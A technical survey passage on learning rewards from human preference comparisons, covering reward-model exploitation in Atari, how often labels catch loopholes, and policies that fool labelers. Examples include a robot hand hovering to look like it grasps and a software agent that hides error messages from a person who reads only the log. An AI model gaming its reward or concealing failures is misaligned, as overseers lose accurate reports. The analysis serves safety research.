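Online training in the 2018 method is in effect a series of 500 short runs, each on a frozen reward model. Each run lasts 100,000 steps, or nearly two hours of game time, and nothing prevents exploitation until the reward model is refit at the end. Online updating works if each run is too short for the policy to exploit the reward model much.

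Suppose that during one round of Hero the agent starts firing shots that narrowly miss spiders, because the reward model overrates those shots. After the round, the program randomly picks 25-step clips from that round and pairs them. One pair contains a clip of near misses, with a total learned reward of 3, and a clip in which the agent kills a spider, with a total of 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the near misses a 0.88 probability of being preferred, but the oracle picks the kill because it scores more points in the game.

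The program adds this answer to the database and trains the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs. Training lowers the total predicted reward for the near misses and raises it for the kill. The model gives similar rewards to similar screens, so the correction also lowers the reward for near misses that no labeler saw. This helps especially against exploits, because an agent that has found one tends to repeat it.

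The policy then has to stop exploiting the loophole. The agent stores its steps from the last ten rounds, and the program recomputes their rewards with the refitted model, so the agent learns that old near misses are worth little before it plays again. The program also samples a step more often if the agent's last estimate for it was badly wrong, which should speed up the unlearning.

Ibarz and colleagues compare online updating to adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on images altered to make it fail. In online updating, the policy finds the reward model's failures by searching for high learned reward. The comparison is limited because an altered image usually keeps its known label, while a new behaviour needs a labeler's judgment. Both methods correct only the failures that the search has found.

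New labels can correct exploitation only after it has begun, so some exploitation is unavoidable. The temporary score drops in the 2018 online runs fit this pattern, but the paper does not report how long they lasted or how many runs had them.

The 10% allowance for random answers can also slow a repair, because the formula treats the first correct answer against a loophole the same way as an accidental one. If a loophole clip's total is 3 above that of a better clip and a person prefers the better clip, the gradient that pulls the two totals together is 0.95 under the plain formula, where the maximum is 1, and 0.44 with the allowance. With the allowance, the gradient falls to 0.11 at a gap of 5 and to less than 0.001 at a gap of 10. A grossly overrated loophole could therefore survive several correct answers. The 2018 reward model also had a penalty on large outputs, which should keep such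 gaps rare, and neither Atari paper reports a repair that stalled for this reason.

### From fifty pairs a round to five

The speed of a repair depends on how soon a labeler sees the exploit. After the first 500 labels, the full 2018 schedule spread 6,300 over 50 million steps, with the rate falling as in the 2017 Atari runs. Adding up the factor 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000) over all steps T gives about 12 million, so the number of pairs per round is

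$$n(T) \approx \frac{6{,}300 \times 100{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000}\cdot\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T+5{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{53}{1+T/5{,}000{,}000}$$

The number of pairs per round falls from 53 at the start to 26 after 5 million steps, 9 after 25 million and 5 at the end. The last round's five pairs contain ten clips, which cover 250 of its 100,000 steps.

If a loophole fills 5% of play, a round of ten clips has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including it. On average, the loophole would take two and a half rounds, or 250,000 steps, to appear in a sample. A reduced schedule with 1,133 labels would provide less than one pair per round at the end, when the per-round chance would be about 8%.

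Each label compares two clips, so it provides information about how an exploit ranks against other play only if exactly one of the clips shows the exploit. If the exploit makes up a share p of play, a randomly sampled pair meets this condition with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Share of play | Exploit appears in at least one of 10 clips | At least one useful pair among 5 | At least one useful pair among 50 |
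|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 39% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 39% | 99% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 10% | 63% |

A loophole becomes easier to catch as the policy exploits it more often, but harder again once the exploit has replaced most other behaviour. Late in training, an exploit that takes up 99% of play is as hard to correct as one that takes up 1%.

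These figures depend on three simplifying assumptions: each clip lies wholly inside or outside the loophole, the exploit's share stays constant during the round, and one correct label is enough to matter. In practice, a clip may show part of the loophole, and exploits shorter than a clip would turn up more often than calculated. The 2018 program held back about 37% of the labels to check for overfitting. If it held back the same share of new pairs, the chance that a 5% loophole appears in a late pair used for training is about 27%.

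Spreading the labels evenly would provide 12 or 13 pairs in every round and raise the 40% chance to about 73%, but it would leave far fewer labels for the early rounds. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, compared decaying, constant and increasing schedules with the same total number of labels. The schedule made little difference in most of its simulated robot tasks. *B-Pref* measured only the true return in this comparison, so the results don't show which schedule repairs exploits fastest.

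The synthetic oracle labelled clips after every round, but people labelled them about every six hours, or once per 12 rounds. A full run therefore received new human labels about 42 times instead of 500. Twelve rounds late in training yield about 60 pairs of clips, so each batch would almost certainly show a loophole that took up 5% of play. But the policy could exploit that loophole for up to 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of game time, before anyone judged it.

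In the 2017 Atari runs, the reward model and the policy trained simultaneously rather than in rounds. The reward model processed about one label for every ten agent steps and cycled through its latest 3,000 labels, so a new label could affect the reward within one cycle, or about 30,000 steps. Each new label was also 1/3,000 of the training data, compared with 1/6,800 at the end of the full 2018 schedule, which kept every label.

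Some old labels may be what keeps a loophole closed, so dropping them could reopen it. Under the 5,500-label schedule, if its frames are counted as agent steps, a label collected at 5 million steps would leave the buffer at about 37 million. The reward model could then return to its earlier mistake, and the policy could find the loophole again. Christiano and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

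### Conditions for a repair

Even when an exploit is sampled for labeling, labelers can catch it only if it is visible in a clip of less than two seconds. They judge each clip on its own, so an agent that repeats a ten-second loop can look like a competent player in every clip.

The labeler must then judge the exploit correctly. A person may be deceived by the video, or may like behaviour that the score penalizes. An oracle avoids both problems, but in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge it will usually call a tie between an exploit and other play that earns nothing. A tie still lowers the reward of an overrated clip, though in the example with a gap of 3 it pushes less than half as hard as a preference for the other clip. Repeated ties can bring the exploit's reward down to that of aimless play, which may be enough to move the policy away from the exploit.

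Finally, the policy must be able to recover from the exploit. If it has stopped trying other behaviors, lowering the exploit's reward gives it no information about what to do instead. To avoid this problem, Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model before the policy. The 2018 agent was better protected because its replay buffer always kept the expert's demonstrations.

Recovery is also possible only if the damage can be undone. An Atari game can be restarted, but a real robot that spends hours exploiting its reward model may break something before the next batch of labels arrives.

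### Choosing which clips to label

Choosing clip pairs by uncertainty, measured by ensemble disagreement or by how close a single model's prediction is to 50–50, might catch loopholes sooner than random sampling. But if every network overrates an exploit, a pair showing it will have low measured uncertainty, and the labeler is less likely to see that pair than under random sampling.

Neither of the original Atari papers found a consistent benefit from uncertainty sampling, but later results were better. On a four-legged walking task, *B-Pref* found that both kinds of uncertainty sampling beat random choice, even though the simulated teacher answered more of their questions with ties. Choosing clips to cover as many different situations as possible did not beat random choice and took longer. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports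 that disagreement sampling reliably produced the best policies. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, entropy-based selection gave only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour in each question mattered much more.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the weak results. Many newer methods pick clips from a store of all the agent's past behaviour. In a simple navigation task, they found that both random and disagreement sampling mostly chose behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model overall without helping the current policy. Choosing only recent clips improved learning. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the full store.

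This supports the account of repair above, because a labeler can mark down an exploit only if the clips come from the policy that uses it. It explains the 2018 result less well, even though Hu and colleagues cite that result as part of the puzzle. Ibarz and colleagues already took their clips from the latest round, so old behaviour can't be why disagreement sampling failed to help them.

Using recent clips also makes the reward model more specialised. Hu and colleagues aim for accuracy around the current policy rather than everywhere. That suits a developer who needs one working policy, but the relearning experiments suggest that it could make the reward model worse for training a later policy.

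### Searching for loopholes before the policy does

Online labels correct a behaviour only after the agent has tried it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead have a program invent behaviour and ask a person to judge it. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from random play how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

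$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. J measures how useful a label would be. The program uses four versions of J, which favour behaviour that has a high learned reward, has a low learned reward, makes an ensemble of reward models disagree, or differs from all behaviour labelled so far. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the reward models. This cycle repeats before any agent acts on the reward.

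Searching for states with high learned reward directly tests for exploitation. In a navigation task, the initial demonstrations ran from the lower left to a goal farther up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated from them and wrongly gave even higher reward to positions past the goal. The search proposed positions in the upper right corner, the simulated user marked them neutral, and the false reward disappeared.

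One experiment compared ReQueST with a version of online updating that labelled only what a policy did in the training environment. The agent always started in the lower left during training, and in the upper right, next to a trap, during testing. The online method's training data never included the trap, and its agent fell into it in 75% of test runs. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

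The test favoured ReQueST because the designers had placed the danger where the training policy would rarely go. When training and test had the same starting conditions, ReQueST did no better than the online method in the navigation task and an image-classification task, and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game, also with matching starting conditions, it did better because its questions much more often showed the car leaving the road.

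The method's success depended on more than its search for high reward. In the navigation task, removing the search for disagreement hurt performance, but removing the search for high reward did not. In car racing, the search for low reward mattered most because it supplied examples of unsafe driving.

All the users were simulated and answered according to the true reward, and each result comes from three random seeds. The navigation task used a hand-coded model of movement, so ReQueST didn't have to learn one. In car racing, the first version of the search produced trajectories that people could not have understood, so the researchers restricted it to start from real game states. Reddy and colleagues name the need for a good model of the environment as the main practical limit. Gathering data for that model may require visiting unsafe states.

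### What theory promises for an updated objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that regular updates can make an incomplete objective safe to pursue under certain assumptions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot maximises a proxy objective that includes only J < L of those attributes. If extreme trade-offs are always bad for the person and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any fixed proxy eventually makes the person worse off, and there is no limit to the loss.

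A two-attribute version of their example shows why updates help. Let A be a website's advertising revenue and B the diversity of its content, both at least 0. The person values A + B, and resources require A² + B² ≤ 100. The site starts at A = 2 and B = 9.8, for a value of 11.8. A robot told to maximise A moves resources from B to A. The value rises to 14.1 when both are about 7.1, then falls back to 11.8 at A = 9.8 and to 10 when B reaches 0. If the person intervenes before A reaches 9.8, the value is higher than at the start, and it is highest if they intervene when A is about 7.1.

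To choose the proxy, the person ranks the attributes by sensitivity, which is how much an attribute adds to their utility U relative to the resources C it uses:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

If the proxy covers the J attributes to which true utility is most sensitive, then within some neighbourhood of the current state, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. The person must update the proxy before the robot leaves that neighbourhood. If the robot's maximum speed is ε and the time between updates is δ, it can move at most ε × δ between updates, so this distance must fit inside the neighbourhood. The guarantee holds until true utility is equally sensitive to the top J + 1 attributes.

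The theorem assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces unmentioned attributes only as much as improving the proxy requires. Without this assumption, the robot could destroy a great deal of B for a tiny gain in A, and the person could guarantee no better outcome than the one from switching it off immediately. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each update, and the robot must not interfere with the updates. The proof also requires smooth functions with diminishing returns.

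Reinforcement learning from clips meets few of these assumptions. The policy may not be efficient, and a labeler who judges ten clips does not rewrite the objective with full knowledge of the current state. The condition on speed and timing still carries over as a rough guide. A policy that learns faster needs more frequent labels, and the 12-round delay for human labels in 2018 gave the policy room to move 12 times as far as it could under the synthetic schedule. The theorem doesn't give the size of the safe neighbourhood for a learned reward, so a designer can't use it to judge whether 100,000 steps between refits is short enough.

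## Could a policy win by fooling the person who judges the clips?

Online updating repairs an exploit only if the labeler recognises it, and in one early case the labelers did not. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. OpenAI reported in 2017 that the hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

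The published evidence is a few sentences and one animation. OpenAI does not report how often the trick appeared, how many labels the evaluators had given when it did, or whether the lines would have worked in other tasks. Grasping is not among the eight robot tasks in the 2017 paper, so the paper has no learning curve for it. Later accounts repeat the story without adding data.

A robot hand can stop in front of an object without having learned to do so from human approval. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes a simulated arm that often placed its gripper in front of a block, in a position that looked like a reasonable grasp from the camera's angle. Its reward was based on the block's position in the simulator, so there was no judge to fool. The policy saw the scene through a single camera and may have had the same trouble judging depth as a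 person would. OpenAI does not say what the 2017 policy received as input.

### An accurate model of a mistaken judge

In Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the frozen reward models gave high reward to behaviour that the oracle would not have preferred. The reward model in the grasping task may not have made this mistake. It was trained to predict which clip a person would choose, and people chose clips that looked like a grasp. It could predict those choices correctly even if the labelers misjudged whether the hand had grasped the object.

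When a policy fools the judges, the usual checks don't catch it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stays high because the same people judge those clips and make the same mistakes. The models in an ensemble tend to agree because they are all trained on the same mistaken labels. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse, since each new comparison between a hover and a visibly failed reach trains the reward model further to prefer the hover.

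A policy can get more reward by fooling the labelers than by doing the task, even if the labelers are right most of the time. Suppose the learned reward equals the chance that a labeler takes a clip for a grasp. If the policy manages a real grasp in one attempt out of ten, and a hover passes for a grasp nine times out of ten, hovering earns 0.9 and attempting a real grasp earns 0.1. If the labelers learn to spot two thirds of the hovers that used to fool them, hovering still earns 0.3.

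Giving the reward model better information than the labeler has does not help. In the 2017 robot tasks, the reward model received the simulator's numerical readings while the labeler watched a video. The network could easily use those readings to distinguish hovering from grasping, but the labels would train it to reward both.

A recent robot experiment shows the other kind of error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a frozen reward model that scores camera images. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised these rates by 13.9 and 1.6 points, respectively. The wrong drawer is clearly visible in the images, so a person could have corrected the reward model with ordinary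 labels, whereas in the grasping task the person would have needed a different picture.

Luo and colleagues also explain why a false success can spread even when real successes score at least as high. In their training method, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace, and early in training most of those are plain failures. By the same reasoning, hovering can become more common as long as it looks better than missing the object.

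### What a clip leaves out

The 2017 format gave labelers little information, since each robot clip showed the scene from one camera for 1.5 seconds. To save labelers' time, Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clip length in the range where the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame.

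A grasp is hard to judge from a 1.5-second clip. Lifting the hand would show whether it had grasped the object, but the clip may end before the lift. The contractors were also told to judge only what the clip showed, which kept them from guessing what came next.

Some things don't appear in a video, such as torques, which the researchers stopped penalizing in the robot tasks. So labelers could not have taught a robot to move gently, even if they had wanted to.

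The instructions did cover a few events that labelers might not see. In the pendulum task, where the pendulum could swing off the side of the screen, labelers were to prefer a clip with a visible upright pendulum to one with no visible pendulum. In Atari, they were to treat a clip that might contain a frame of the player's death as definitely bad. Both rules covered cases where evidence was missing, but such a rule would not have helped with the hand, because nothing seemed to be missing.

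### When looking good is the objective

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what the method learns if labelers see only part of what happens. Let s be the full course of events and G(s) its true return. The labeler sees only O(s), such as the video from one camera, and has a belief B about which events could have produced it. The labeler values the clip at the average true return under that belief:

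$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose a labeler compares clips by their apparent return, meaning the return each clip seems to earn from the labeler's limited view, and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry rule. The labeler's only errors then come from noise and the limited view. With unlimited comparisons, the standard method recovers the apparent return, up to a constant, and the policy learns whatever behavior looks best to the labeler.

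The difference between the two returns can go either way. A policy's overestimation error is the average of max(0, G_obs − G) over its behaviour, and its underestimation error is the average of max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the overestimation error is larger and the apparent return is higher.
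- *Overjustification* means that the underestimation error is smaller and the true return is lower. The policy gives up some real value to make its good work visible.

They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking one must show at least one of these failures, assuming the same events always produce the same view. The apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy because it has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation. Neither failure is defined in terms of intent.

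Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while a person reads only the log. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the log reports it and −5 if the agent has hidden the error, because the fault is then harder to find. A success prints the same message whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so an empty log means that the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure.

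| Agent's choice | True return | Apparent return if the labeler thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability 0.2 | Apparent return if that probability is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |

The trusting labeler teaches the agent to hide its errors, with an overestimation error of 2, while the suspicious labeler teaches it to install normally. The switch comes at a probability of 0.8. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the learned behaviour changed exactly at the threshold the theory predicted. A hand covering an object corresponds to the empty log, and the 2017 labelers were evidently trusting.

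Suspicious labelers can also make a policy behave worse. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints nothing, and the labeler suspects that an empty log means the agent did no work. The agent then turns on a long, detailed log, which the labeler dislikes reading but which proves that the installation happened. A robot trained by suspicious labelers might likewise stop to show every object to the camera before putting it down.

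### Can the reward model allow for what the labeler sees?

If the labeler knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear, because the apparent return would equal the true return on average, whatever the camera showed. This case is unrealistic, but labelers who have learned about the hovering trick come somewhat closer to it.

A designer could instead build the labeler's limited view into the training of the reward model. The model would then have to explain each choice by the average of its returns under the labeler's belief. Lang and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data and a perfectly known belief, this determines the true return only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which they write as

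$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first part, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the labeler's belief, whatever the labeler sees. The second part, im Γ, contains the returns that are sums of rewards for individual states. A change in both would leave every label the same, so more labels can't rule it out.

The software example has such an ambiguity. Suppose a labeler who sees a success message believes that the agent ran the installation normally with probability 0.9 and with errors suppressed with probability 0.1. A return of 6 for both runs fits the labels perfectly. So do returns of 5 for the normal run and 15 for the suppressed one, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. A policy trained on the second pair of returns would suppress errors. In the example with the detailed log, only one change to the returns averages to zero under the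 labeler's belief, and it cannot be a sum of rewards for states, so the labels determine the true return.

Lang and colleagues tested this in four small settings with a simulated labeler whose belief the learner knew exactly. The standard method found a suboptimal policy in all four. The method that modeled the labeler's belief found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

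If the labels leave no ambiguity about the return, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the learned return. Otherwise, some of the returns that fit the labels lead to worse policies than ignoring what the judge can't see. The designer of a grasping robot would also have to write down what people believe about everything a picture doesn't show. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter, such as whether the hand is holding the object.

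### Vision-language models in the labeler's place

Many robotics researchers now use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, to judge whether an attempt succeeded. These models make mistakes much like the one in 2017. In *RoboReward* (2026), a model designed for robotics gave the highest score to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it.

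In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded, which makes them trusting labelers in Lang and colleagues' terms.

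The clearest test of a blind spot is in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm has to put a cube in a tray and let go. The camera is low and in front, so the tray's rim can hide the gap under a cube that the gripper is still holding. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, saw the final frame. It accepted 148 of 160 attempts in which the arm held the cube below the rim, and none of 160 in which the arm held it above the rim.

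Guan and colleagues then trained a policy on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge had no influence on it. Compared with an untrained policy, success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and the share of attempts that ended with a held cube but still passed the judge fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining held cubes, up from 31.1%, because more of them were below the rim. Refitting the policy to all its attempts, good and bad, had already raised this rate to 41.4%, so the fitting procedure explains part of the increase. Hidden failures can therefore become a larger share of all failures even when the policy isn't rewarded for hiding them.

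When the judge did choose the training data, its blind spots mattered more, though not in every setting. A smaller judge, using the same low camera, often accepted cubes lying on the table behind the tray. Policies trained on its choices left the cube there in 15.4% of final attempts, compared with 1.2% when the researchers kept the number of wrong approvals the same but spread them at random over the failures. In an earlier round of experiments, this was the only one of seven settings with a known blind spot where training made the wrongly accepted kind of failure more common than at the start. In the other six, such failures became rarer, though usually by less than with correct labels.

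### More views, longer clips and "can't tell"

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class the labeler's limited view as a tractable problem, meaning that better practice could solve it without giving up the method. They class the broader problem that people can be misled as fundamental, and include in it language models that sound confident when they are wrong.

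A second camera is the most direct remedy. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the judge checked a second view only after accepting an attempt in the first, which limited the extra work to those attempts. The table gives the final success rate of policies trained on the judge's choices. Policies trained on success labels from the simulator reached 97.0%.

| Judge, task and camera | One view | One view, stricter threshold | Second view after approval |
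|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, stacking, low | 91.4 | 72.8 | 93.8 |
| Smaller, stacking, oblique | 85.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Smaller, tray, low | 75.6 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Smaller, tray, oblique | 96.4 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Larger, stacking, low | 95.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Larger, stacking, oblique | 87.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| Larger, tray, low | 95.6 | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Larger, tray, oblique | 84.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The second view never did much harm, but a stricter threshold lowered the result in the first row by almost 19 points. That threshold was so high that only about a third of real successes passed, which left the policy too little to learn from. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a milder threshold, which required the judge to give "yes" a probability above 0.8, greatly reduced false approvals. But a threshold cannot separate a hover from a grasp if the judge gives both the same probability of "yes".

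The camera also has to show what the judge needs to see. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot experiment in which a vision-language model estimated progress from video. Its estimates improved training in four of seven tasks and hurt it in two, which the researchers blamed on a top-down camera that could not show progress. Navasardyan and colleagues found that cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome improved their best judge by only 2.4 points. The white lines added in 2017 addressed the same kind of problem by making the gap visible without changing the camera.

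Longer clips would show that a hand never lifts anything, provided they include the attempt to lift. But if labeling time grows in proportion to clip length, doubling the length would turn five hours of labeling into roughly ten. Longer clips also would not help with anything the camera doesn't show, such as torque.

Labelers could also answer "can't tell" more often, though Christiano and colleagues asked theirs to use it as little as possible. Dropping a doubtful pair avoids teaching the reward model a wrong answer, but it also leaves the doubtful behaviour without labels, and the reward model still assigns it a reward. Labelers could instead mark hidden outcomes as worse, as in the pendulum task. This would lower the reward for those outcomes, but it would also penalise real grasps that the hand happens to cover. *SPEAR* (2026) avoids doubtful pairs by predicting which ones its vision-language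 judge can answer and asking only about those that are both answerable and informative. This filter does not catch a hover that looks like a grasp, because the judge answers that pair without any sign of doubt.

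## What goes wrong when sincere human judgments differ from the score?

In the grasping case, the labelers wanted what the designers wanted but misjudged what the clips showed. Labelers can also see a clip correctly and still disagree with the score, because they value something it leaves out or are trying to teach the agent. The 2017 and 2018 researchers both ran the same tasks with human labelers and with the synthetic oracle, which gives some idea of how much these disagreements matter.

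### People against the oracle

In most of the 2017 robot tasks, 700 human labels were about as effective as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. In most Atari games, 5,500 human labels performed the same as or slightly worse than 5,500 synthetic ones, and often about as well as 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of work, which can concentrate labels on a narrow part of the game.

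In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used human labelers only in the setup with demonstrations and without automatic labels. Human labels gave results similar to the oracle's synthetic labels in most games, but Ibarz and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels were more effective overall. The table lists the tasks where either group of researchers reports a marked difference.

| Task | Year | Human labels compared with the oracle's | Researchers' explanation |
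|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2017 | clearly better | labelers put standing upright first |
| Enduro | 2017 | clearly better | labelers rewarded progress towards passing a car |
| Qbert | 2017 | worse, stuck on the first level | short clips may be confusing |
| BeamRider | 2018 | better | probably implicit reward shaping |
| Breakout | 2018 | clearly worse | labelers put hitting the ball before scoring |
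| Montezuma's Revenge | 2018 | clearly worse | labelers punished deaths and made mistakes |
| Pong | 2018 | clearly worse | labelers put hitting the ball before scoring |

Each 2017 human result is a single run, so some of these differences could be luck. An author labeled the clips for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The comparison also favours the oracle, which labels clips using the same score later used to grade the agent. A labeler who taught the agent something better than what the score rewards would look worse in the results.

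### Paying for progress

Reward shaping means giving reward for steps towards a goal, so that the agent can learn before it first reaches the goal by accident. But the agent may keep collecting this reward without ever reaching the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping is safe because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a potential, such as closeness to the goal, and rewards the agent for the change in potential at each step. A step back then cancels the reward for the step forward.

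The human labels that worked in 2017 had roughly this structure. In Enduro, the contractors' guide favored passing cars and not being passed, so an agent that fell back lost what it had gained by catching up. In Ant, labelers preferred an upright robot and used speed to the right as the tie-breaker, so a robot that stood still would lose to one that walked upright. Ant's own reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less than the labelers' preference.

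In Pong and Breakout, the 2018 labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent trained on their labels sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Suppose a hit is worth 1 and a lost ball is worth −0.3. A long rally with one hit every 60 steps earns 0.017 per step. If a loop of serve, easy hit and lost ball takes 30 steps, it earns 0.7 per loop, or 0.023 per step. The loop is better as long as the penalty for a lost ball is less than half the reward for a hit. In Breakout, the labelers may have been following instructions, because the 2017 guide lists hitting the ball with the paddle first, although only breaking blocks scores points. The guide's Pong entry covers only winning and losing points.

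In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers punished deaths, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an early attempt to reach the key succeeds one time in ten and the key is worth 5. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average. If each of the nine failures is a death with a penalty of 1, the average falls to −0.4, and standing still is better. The labelers were right that good players avoid dying, but the penalty, which matched the 2017 guide's rule on deaths, caused harm while the agent was still a bad player.

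Ibarz and colleagues expected people to help most in games that need exploration, because a person can reward a promising direction long before the agent scores. The labelers preferred clips of the agent heading in a promising direction, but their answers created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

Suppose the reward model gives 1 for each step to the right, towards a door, and 0 for any other step. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, an agent that alternates right and left steps forever earns a discounted total of about 50, while walking 20 steps to the door earns about 18. Once there, the agent should go through only if the discounted learned reward beyond the door is also about 50. Labeling each step back as worse than standing still would remove the incentive to pace. An agent that turns around less often is harder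 to correct, because each short clip may show it walking purposefully in one direction.

### Feedback meant for a learner

Ibarz and colleagues cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that people are bad at shaping reward. That paper showed something narrower, that people judge an action partly by what they expect of the agent.

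In one experiment, online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way on two walks. On the third walk, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Workers with a bad dog gave the first step of the third walk an average rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. The step was identical in all three groups, so the ratings could not all come from one fixed reward for that step.

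MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback reflects the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a person scores an action by the return expected after taking it, minus the return expected from the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. If three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10, a beginner that nearly always takes the worst one deserves about +5 for taking the middle one. An agent that has mastered the best action deserves −5 for the same choice. A program that stores the early praise as a permanent reward will keep rewarding a half-right action. Earlier researchers found that treating feedback this way often creates cycles that an agent can repeat for reward.

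The COACH algorithm uses each rating to make the agent's recent actions more or less likely, rather than adding ratings up into a reward to maximise. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. This suggests that people can teach well when the algorithm interprets their feedback correctly, but a single trainer who helped to write the algorithm is weak evidence about people in general.

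The dog experiment used ratings of single actions. Comparisons should suffer less from shifting expectations, because a labeler judges two clips against each other, but they don't eliminate the problem. The 2018 program kept every label, so an early preference for wandering that looked promising stayed in the data after the agent could do better. Later labels could outweigh it only by favoring other behavior.

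### Judging more than the clip contains

The oracle adds up the points inside a clip, and the method assumes that people do something similar. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, the car narrowly avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape loses points, so the oracle prefers the first clip, while most people would prefer the second.

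Their alternative assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning less departure from the best possible play. When outcomes don't depend on chance, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

where V\* is the most reward that the best policy could still collect from a state. Suppose a crash costs 10 and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts in safety (V\* = 0), loses nothing during the clip and ends with an unavoidable crash (V\* = −10), so its regret is 10. The second starts with a scrape as the best available outcome (V\* = −1), takes the scrape and ends in safety, so its regret is 0.

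Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted human preferences in a grid world better than summed reward did, and that policies trained with the regret model tended to be better. The model assumes that labelers can recognise good play, which is doubtful for Atari contractors who had played a game for five minutes.

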